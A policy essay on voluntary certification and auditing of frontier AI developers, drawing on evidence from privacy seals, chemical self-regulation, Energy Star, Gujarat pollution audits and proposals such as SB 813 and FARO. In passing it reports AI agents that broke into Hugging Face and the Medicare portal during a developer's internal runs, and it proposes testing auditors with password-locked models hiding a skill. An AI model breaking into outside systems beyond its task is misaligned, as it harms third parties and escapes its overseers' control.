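Incomplete membership would also weaken a voluntary scheme for AI, as it does in gene synthesis. Trout describes one reason, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten well-meaning developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If seven join a scheme that prevents all their mistakes, there is still about a 14% chance that at least one of the other three releases it. Newcomers may be slow to join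 without pressure, judging by the new reactor companies, which resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do.

The largest difference from AI is that the earlier groups studied things that changed little. A boiler plate or a relief valve behaves much the same from one year to the next, so each investigation helped to prevent later accidents. Biologists in the 1970s initially knew almost as little about the worst outcomes as AI researchers do now, but they could test whether a weakened bacterium survived in the human gut, and the bacterium did not become more capable during the tests.

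## When do certificates mislead?

In the earlier industries, voluntary schemes with a good record had backing from a government or an insurer. A certificate for frontier AI would have to work largely by informing people, so customers and officials would need good reason to believe that certified developers are safer than others. Researchers have tested whether certified firms are safer in other industries, with mixed results.

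*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) shows that certification should raise a buyer's trust in a firm only if trustworthy firms are more likely to be certified than untrustworthy ones. This condition can fail because the examiner passes too many untrustworthy firms, because too few trustworthy firms apply, or both.

### An illustrative example

In this invented example, 100 sound and 100 unsound AI developers apply for a certificate. The auditor passes 90% of the sound applicants and 30% of the unsound ones, so 90 sound and 30 unsound developers are certified. A customer who picks a certified developer at random has a 75% chance of getting a sound one, compared with 50% if she picks from all 200.

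Now suppose the auditor depends on developers' fees and passes 60% of the unsound applicants. It then certifies 90 sound and 60 unsound developers, so the share of certified developers that are sound falls to 60%.

Suppose also that only half of the sound developers apply, perhaps because they already have a good reputation. Then 45 sound and 60 unsound developers are certified, so 43% of certified developers are sound. The customer would now do better to choose at random, and better still to choose an uncertified developer, because 55 of those 95, or 58%, are sound.

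The same result follows from multiplying odds:

odds that a certified developer is sound = starting odds × (application rate of sound ÷ application rate of unsound) × (pass rate of sound ÷ pass rate of unsound)

In the last case the odds are 1 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so 43% of certified developers are sound. A strict auditor can make up for a poor pool of applicants. With the original 30% pass rate for unsound developers, the odds would be 1 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and 60% of certified developers would be sound even though half of the sound ones stayed away.

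The two problems can make each other worse. The second, which economists call adverse selection, is that the firms with the most to hide are the most eager to join. If customers notice that the certificate means little, sound developers gain less from it and more of them stop applying. But customers may take a long time to notice. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Such investors could use a certificate, but they would struggle to tell a strict one from a lax one.

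### Seals that attract the wrong firms

Edelman found adverse selection among websites. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of online privacy in the 2000s, charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a seal and relied mainly on their own descriptions of their practices. Edelman checked which of about half a million of the most visited websites had the seal, then compared this with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware.

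Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. In terms of Edelman's condition, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, while about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites did.

TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms, and TRUSTe's members still did worse. The membership also seems to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman had only current test results, so this trend depends on the assumption that sites had not changed their behaviour since joining. The trend is consistent with a scheme that builds its reputation on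 respectable founding members and then sells its seal to less respectable ones.

TRUSTe did little to remove bad members. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and it never required a member to change anything in response to the 3,416 complaints it received after January 2003.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor partly measured things TRUSTe had never promised to control, such as how much email a site sends. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in the programme and that a database error had put a third on its list. This weakens his examples more than his statistics. TRUSTe also wrote that an accreditation programme like its own "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", which is the error that most damages a certificate.

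A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though this could be due to chance. Among complex sites, Edelman estimated that BBBOnLine's seal was associated with lower trustworthiness, but that result could also be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 privacy seals and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. When firms can choose their certifier, a strict one can lose most of the market to a lax one.

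The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. Each year they assessed themselves and sent in the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association had expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

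King and Lenox compared members of an industry self-regulation programme with non-members and concluded that such programmes are hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions. They warn that membership can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes careful and careless firms look alike to outsiders. In one analysis, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. In another, which accounted for lasting differences between plants, membership had no clear effect either way.

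In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain why neither result was conclusive. Firms that found it unusually hard to cut pollution might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. The second analysis relied on the few plants whose membership changed and on poor output data.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join and so enrol its Louisiana plant too. If the pressure in New Jersey has no other effect on the Louisiana plant, any resulting change there is due to the programme. Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size. In some analyses, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity,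 was 7% to 9% higher than comparable non-members'. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 6% a year, so on those estimates membership set plants back by roughly a year.

The study measured plant size by number of employees, which is an imperfect guide to output. It also mostly covers the programme before it required outside verification. In 2002 the industry answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

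### A gas-powered alarm clock

Some certifiers don't check what applicants tell them. In 2009 and 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, tested Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers and applied to certify 20 products that didn't exist.

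Investigators posing as manufacturers submitted 20 fake products to Energy Star, which certified 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. The certified products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an air cleaner that the fake company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. When officials queried a dehumidifier that was 20% more efficient than any on their list, the investigators confirmed the figure by email and got the certificate. Real companies then tried to order goods from two of the fake manufacturers.

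Officials rejected the ventilating fan and the light bulb because they contacted someone other than the applicant. The investigators claimed that a designated laboratory had tested the fan, but the laboratory had no record of it. The bulb was rejected for much the same reason. For the air cleaner, officials asked whether it met a safety standard and accepted the applicant's word.

The investigation shows that a dishonest company could easily get the label, but not how many did. GAO chose the products itself and did not test the programme's checks on goods already in shops. The agencies in charge had already planned to have most types of product independently tested before certification. Graham reports in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that they made the programme less vulnerable to fraud.

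### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Energy Star lacked outside checks, but the Indian state of Gujarat had plenty of outside auditors and their reports were still unreliable. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and one who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and the average fee of about 24,000 rupees was less than the work would have cost most auditors, so some were presumably not taking all the measurements.

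Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
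- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke. When engineers repeated the measurements at those factories, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Auditors had put 73% of their readings just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

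Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed group, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. Those factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, and they argue that each depends on the others. An auditor who gets higher pay without checks can keep the money without reporting more accurately. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checks. Auditors began reporting noticeably more pollution when the accuracy bonus started, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They also warn that the checkers might begin to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer.

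The conflict of interest also arises outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### Certificates that went with better results

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also lets firms choose and pay their auditors, but the findings on it are more favourable. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act classed as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for past emissions and legal compliance, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join.

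Outside audits may explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care. But the facilities Potoski and Prakash studied also faced government inspections and penalties, so a false certificate offered limited protection. The researchers could not assign certificates at random, so their result depends on how well they corrected for differences between certified and uncertified facilities.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), by David Levine and Michael Toffel, matched California companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with similar ones that had not, nearly 1,000 in all. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, jobs and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Companies that were about to grow may have been keener to get certified, and matching can't fully rule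 this out.

These two studies matter for AI because ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate that most leading AI companies hold, also covers a management system. They suggest that such a certificate can accompany real improvement in ordinary performance. But neither study measured rare disasters, and a link between certification and higher sales gives the public little information about safety.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) found almost no difference in patient outcomes between hospitals that had private accreditation and hospitals that state inspectors reviewed instead. The study used the records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over at 4,400 hospitals.

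| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, but small and in opposite directions. The difference in medical deaths did not reach the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The study shows that patients could learn very little from knowing which kind of inspection a hospital had chosen. It doesn't show that inspection is useless, because every hospital in the study had some form of it.

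### What would make an AI certificate credible?

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for changing who chooses and pays the auditor. The other studies also support checking applicants' claims with third parties and removing members that fail. These changes would be harder to make for frontier AI because it has only a handful of leading developers and few people qualified to examine them.

Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions. If only five teams could audit a frontier developer and two had recently worked for it, only three would be eligible, and the developer could get to know all of them. A new team would also need months to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need that kind of initial work. A scheme could fix the term at,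 say, three years and let neither side end it early or renew it.

Paying auditors from a central fund removes the direct financial link between each auditor and its client, but the fund still depends on its largest contributors. If five developers paid equal shares, any one of them could cut the fund's income by a fifth by leaving in protest. Gujarat's factories could not lawfully leave their audit scheme, yet about 30% of them filed no audit in a given year. A voluntary scheme could reduce this risk by collecting several years' fees in advance or by raising part of the money from insurers and governments. It would also have to count non-cash contributions, such as the free use of models that METR accepts.

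Giving each audit a 20% chance of a repeat check works when there are hundreds of factories. With five developers and one audit each a year, there would be one repeat check a year on average, and each developer would have about a 33% chance of avoiding one for five years. The scheme would instead need to repeat part of every audit. The second team would also need the same version of the model, with the same settings and logs, because developers change their models so often.

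Accuracy bonuses are harder still to adapt, because two honest teams can reach very different results, for example if they score cheating differently. A bonus for agreeing with a second team could penalise auditors who found a dangerous skill that the second team had missed. It would be better to reward auditors for finding faults that a second team can reproduce once it knows where to look.

A certifier could also borrow GAO's method of planting failures. It could give an assessor a password-locked model without telling her, then see whether she finds the hidden skill. With enough of these tests, the certifier could directly estimate the share of unsound systems that pass, the figure that moved from 30% to 60% in the example. But audits are expensive, and a small community of assessors would soon hear about the trick.

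Certifiers should publish refusals as well as certificates, because otherwise a developer can keep applying until an auditor passes it. An unsound developer with a 30% chance of passing each audit has about a 66% chance of passing at least one of three, if the auditors judge independently. That is worse than a single audit by the fee-dependent auditor in the example. But when there are only a few developers, each refusal would be major news, so some would choose not to apply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm that documents its weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while a rival that reveals little avoids this exposure. A certifier could give developers time to fix a problem before it publishes the outcome, and leave out details that would help an attacker. It would still have to publish the list of applicants, or developers could withdraw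 quietly when an audit was going badly.

Penalties for false certificates must also apply to certifiers. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, and Edelman suggests that certifiers should be liable when they fall below a reasonable standard of care. Liability would be a weak deterrent against catastrophic failures, since a small audit firm could not pay for the damage. Banning a careless auditor is more practical, but if there are only four auditors, a ban removes a quarter of the capacity, so officials may hesitate. Gujarat's experience also suggests that penalties written into the rules achieve little until someone repeats the measurements to check them.

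The pollution cuts that followed honest audits in Gujarat came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for these factories. The share of pollution readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. A voluntary AI scheme with equally honest auditors would have no such penalty of its own, so its effect on an unsafe developer would depend on whether customers, insurers or a government acted on the auditors' findings.

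## Which voluntary certification schemes have been designed for frontier AI, and why would developers join?

A developer that does badly in a voluntary audit can leave the scheme, so the scheme has power over it only if membership is worth keeping. Certification schemes designed for frontier AI have offered developers protection from lawsuits, access to a market, an advantage with customers and insurers, and a way to prevent stricter laws. Most of these schemes have not been implemented.

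### Protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private certifiers. A developer could then choose a certifier, meet its published standards for safety and security, and undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the criminal but not the developer.

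Ball compares AI developers with phone and electricity companies. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, although a power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire. He expects AI to become as basic to the economy, and thinks no company could pay for all the harm people do with it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a model can write the fraudster's words instead of only carrying them as a phone line does.

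A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection would never cover harm from the developer's own use of its models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during the company's own work, so the victims could have sued OpenAI even if it had held a certificate.

Ball wants several certifiers, so that competition keeps costs down and encourages new methods, such as automated monitoring. But competition can also favour the most lenient certifier, as it did with privacy seals. To counter this, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose protection, even those that had done nothing wrong. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers known for leniency.

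This might not work with only a handful of frontier developers. If they all used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate to do it. Ball calls the measure a blunt instrument and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct.

The safe harbour would also be worth most to developers whose models people misuse most. This is the same adverse selection that Edelman found among websites. Certifiers would have to be strict enough to turn these developers away. Ball suggests ways to keep certifiers independent, such as making their staff sell any shares in AI companies and barring recent industry employees from their boards.

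### How California's bill lost its safe harbour

California came close to adopting a scheme like Ball's. In 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, an unrelated bill, with a plan for private certifiers of AI. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill.

The protection for developers shrank as legislators amended the bill, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

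| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| First version on AI | Attorney general | A certificate is an affirmative defence |
| Next version | Attorney general | A certificate creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| Version of June 2026 | A new state commission | None |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

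With an affirmative defence, a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time. With a rebuttable presumption, the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, a court may only weigh the audit along with the other evidence.

American courts already treat industry practice much the same way in negligence cases. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new equipment. SB 813 may therefore give developers little they didn't already have.

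Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 1% chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit over misuse, an expected cost of $20 million, and that certification costs $5 million a year. An affirmative defence that removed nearly all of this risk would be worth almost $20 million a year, and a presumption that halved it would be worth $10 million. Both are more than certification costs. But if the audit's weight in court reduced the risk by only a tenth, it would be worth $2 million, and the developer would save money by not joining.

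The final law lets auditors apply to become independent verification organisations (IVOs), but it creates no certificate for models. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. It can suspend or remove an IVO for misleading reports, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

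An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the result. Developers can therefore still choose and pay their own assessors, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. A late amendment also narrowed the definition of an AI audit from checking whether a system met minimum safety requirements to examining the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The new definition is closer to a management-system audit than to a test of the model.

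By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for removing them. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO, and an IVO's first annual report is due no sooner than a year after its designation. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown about fifteenfold between the law's signing and the 2028 deadline.

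*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law the first of its kind in the country and says California is leading because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to do so. The law may be the first, but it doesn't require developers to hire an IVO and gives them little reason to.

The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7. Various AI safety groups supported the bill and several technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). By the July 2026 hearing, the bill no longer offered companies any legal protection, and they may have feared that a later law would make its voluntary standards compulsory.

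The June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if the legislature also enacted AB 1405, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI auditors. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let the public report an auditor's misconduct. The bills were meant to create two tiers, with AB 1405 setting basic rules for every auditor and SB 813 covering a smaller group, the IVOs, which the committee's analysis calls "super-auditors". Legislators later removed the link, so SB 813 no longer depends on AB 1405.

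### Access to the American market

Other designers offer developers the right to sell their products as a reason to join. They model their schemes on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that such a body can investigate and fine its members and exclude firms from the market.

A Lawfare article proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and by July both Google and the head of its AI laboratory had published versions of the idea.

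Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). The industry would pay for it, a federal department would oversee it, and its board would combine independent directors with company representatives. A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model, defined at first as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Government or FARO experts would soon replace that figure with a measure of how much a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction.

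Each member would publish its own safety framework, covering its risk thresholds, security and plans for incidents. Once a year, an independent auditor would check whether the company had followed the framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company itself would attest to the FARO that it had done so. Tests of the models would come later, once the FARO had agreed on common standards to test them against.

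This audit would be weak in its early years. A company that writes its own framework can pass by promising little, just as members of Responsible Care set their own targets. Google would give auditors a standard set of documents, such as model cards (developers' published descriptions of their models), whereas even AAL-1, the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues define, gives auditors access to the models.

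The auditor would send the report to the FARO in confidence, after the company had a chance to address the findings. INPO also keeps its inspection results confidential, but it can pass damaging information to a regulator that can close a plant. Whether confidentiality would be acceptable at the FARO therefore depends on its powers, which Google leaves unclear. The paper describes the organizations it uses as models for the FARO as enforcing binding rules, but Google's head of global affairs, Walker (2026), calls the audits voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

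Google's most attractive offer to developers is reciprocity, meaning that other governments would agree to accept a model that the FARO had verified. A company could then pass one review and sell in many countries. Those governments would presumably want more information about a model than a confidential report on paperwork could provide.

Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that the company "is helping define what counts as an AI problem". Google's paper assigns only the most serious dangers to the FARO and leaves most everyday harms to existing law, with some amendments. That division is defensible, but Google has an interest in where the line is drawn because it sells products on both sides of it.

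### Thirty days before release

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes an American standards body that would work with federal agencies and national laboratories and test the models themselves from the start. It would check for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. Any model that scored above set thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open.

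At first, developers would share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests about every three months and eventually write its own tests, which developers couldn't see in advance.

During the voluntary phase, Hassabis's proposal offers developers mainly prestige. They would also gain practice with tests that could later determine whether they can sell their models, and some say in how the body designs those tests. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body to be working before the end of the year.

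This proposal sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over a model two days before release. METR needs at least one or two weeks for its time-horizon tests alone. The review would also miss models that a developer never releases, such as the research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

Hassabis doesn't say who would decide whether the tests had proved reliable, or by when. Without a deadline, the voluntary phase could last for years, as it did with training at American nuclear plants. Legislators could avoid this by setting a date on which the tests become compulsory unless an independent panel finds that they don't work. Developers would then have a reason to help improve the tests, although some might try to discredit them instead.

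### Certifying countries instead of companies

A national scheme can't reach a developer that neither operates nor sells in the country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying states. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's regulators enforced them. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling AI chips to those states.

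Aviation already works partly in this way. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to international standards. In January 2014 it downgraded India, and Indian airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in April 2015. Although the FAA had judged only the Indian regulator, the airlines lost business, which gave them a reason to want a better regulator.

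Under this plan, states join voluntarily, but national law binds their developers. The plan is therefore more a route to binding rules than an interim scheme. The organisation would inspect governments, so AI companies would not need to admit foreign inspectors.

The plan depends on which states join. If the United States stayed out, as its present policy suggests, certified states would have to refuse American AI or abandon the rule. Customs officers would also find it hard to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car part. Restrictions on AI services or chips would be easier to enforce than restrictions on everything made with AI's help.

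OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wants an American-led international forum that would certify countries, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He likens it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. American leadership might make the forum easier for the US government to accept but harder for the Chinese government.

The 2025 expert report for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, which also proposed the Global AGI Observatory, recommends an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI. It presents this alongside a possible UN framework convention and leaves most of the design open, including what a developer would gain from joining. Since there is no AGI to examine yet, the organisers would have to develop their tests on today's frontier models, where the proposal has the same problems as the national schemes.

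### Customers and insurers

Governments can also use their purchasing to reward certification, which requires less new law. The US government has done this for cloud computing since 2011 through a programme called FedRAMP. A cloud company that wants to sell to federal agencies pays an accredited assessor to examine its security, and agencies can reuse the result. A similar rule for AI could cover a developer's incident reporting and internal testing as well as its product.

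How well this would work depends on how much a developer sells to the government. If public contracts brought in 2% of its income and the scheme's conditions delayed its products by a month, it would probably give up the contracts. A joint rule by several governments, or by governments and large banks, would be harder to ignore.

Insurance is part of the incentive to get AIUC-1 certification, because a supplier can use the certificate to reassure both its customers and its insurer. But AIUC-1 was built for products that businesses buy, and AI insurance doesn't yet cover catastrophes, so neither gives a frontier developer much reason to let outsiders inspect its internal research.

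Insurance also conflicts with Ball's safe harbour. If the law protects certified developers from most lawsuits over misuse, they have less need for insurance and insurers have less reason to inspect them. Ball mentions a weaker version, in which the protection would apply only to incidents causing less than, for example, $500 million of damage. That would leave developers liable for the largest losses, which insurers are least willing to cover.

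### Heading off stricter law

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

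As of December 2026, the authority is not known to have launched, though it is sometimes discussed as if it already existed. The September report relied on unnamed sources, and Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

The companies had wanted federal oversight. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering such a watchdog, though it was unclear how it would be funded or what it would test. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a more detailed account of The Information's report, says the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government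 did more.

According to the same account, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its organisers had not decided whether it would test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors.

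Nobody has said what would happen to a member developer that broke the authority's rules. Without the backing of a law and a federal agency, the authority could only expel the developer, which might embarrass it but wouldn't stop it from selling its models.

The main reason to join may therefore be the possibility of stricter government regulation. In November 2026 Australia announced plans for a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on frontier AI companies. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, though the government has not yet published a bill. A developer that already followed the authority's standards could ask Australia to accept them, and might persuade other governments that they didn't need their own laws.

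Some companies would rather not join. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in September that developers already have good reasons of their own to move at a safe pace. Meta has not signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a voluntary declaration in which Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other companies agreed to allow some independent testing. Google has not signed it either, although it helped to design another voluntary scheme. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how the declaration's commitments would be enforced.

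### When does a safety agreement become a cartel?

Antitrust law bars competitors from making certain agreements that harm their customers. Companies can usually agree on how to test a product, but they take more risk if they agree to release products more slowly or set a standard that keeps a rival out. Hassabis's standards body could do both, since he would let it coordinate a slowdown.

In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging".

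Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange suggest why government oversight matters here. In 1963 the Court let an outside dealer sue after the exchange, without giving a reason, ordered its members to cut their direct phone lines to his firms. No federal agency had the power to review the exchange's order. In 1975 the Court let the exchange fix brokers' commissions because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised those commissions. The Standards Authority as now planned would resemble the exchange in the first case, so losing federal oversight would deprive it of legal protection as well as power.

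The authority could reduce the risk by publishing its criteria, explaining any refusals and allowing appeals. Ball suggests that companies share safety information through a third party instead of directly with each other. Neither step would protect an agreement to slow down. The companies would probably need a waiver or a law for that.

### Amodei's two proposals

Amodei asked for binding law in a June 2026 essay, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. He compared frontier models with aeroplanes, which the FAA must certify before they can carry passengers. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI research that could make the other dangers grow faster. Government could block or reverse the release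 of a model that failed.

Hassabis would wait for reliable tests before making them compulsory, whereas Amodei would give an agency the power to block releases from the start. Anthropic was closer to Hassabis in 2024, when it wrote that nobody yet knew the right standards and that people should learn by building a trial version. Amodei now thinks the dangers have arrived. He may be right, but the tests are no more reliable for that, and a developer could lose months of sales because of a bad test.

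Anthropic's accompanying framework is more cautious about what an evaluator can establish. It would require evaluators to read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish their own view of the risks. They could publish almost anything except trade secrets and other confidential information. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, so this would give evaluators more independence, without requiring a pass mark.

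By September Amodei was also asking for evaluators with permanent access to AI companies, who would verify safety measures as work went on. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed his wider call to slow down. Most of the 2026 incidents happened in companies' internal runs, so permanent access addresses them more directly than a test before release. Such an evaluator, like an AAL-3 auditor, might have seen OpenAI's June alert while the run was still going.

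She could not have stopped the run unless her contract or the law gave her that power. People who work inside a company for a long time may also come to see things as its staff do. The FAA has long let some employees of aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that some of these employees at Boeing had failed to pass on safety concerns. Evaluators employed by an outside body would be less exposed to this pressure, particularly if they rotated between companies every few years.

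Musk suggested that competing developers test each other's models before release. Developers have the necessary skills and computers, and a rival has a strong incentive to look hard for faults. But a rival also gains from delaying a competitor's product and from seeing how it works, so a neutral party would still have to check its findings.

### The designs compared

OpenAI wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* in June that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments". Several of the designs in this table would rely on law to make joining worthwhile or to attach consequences to failure. AIUC-1 is the only one that already issues certificates, and no IVO exists yet under California's law.

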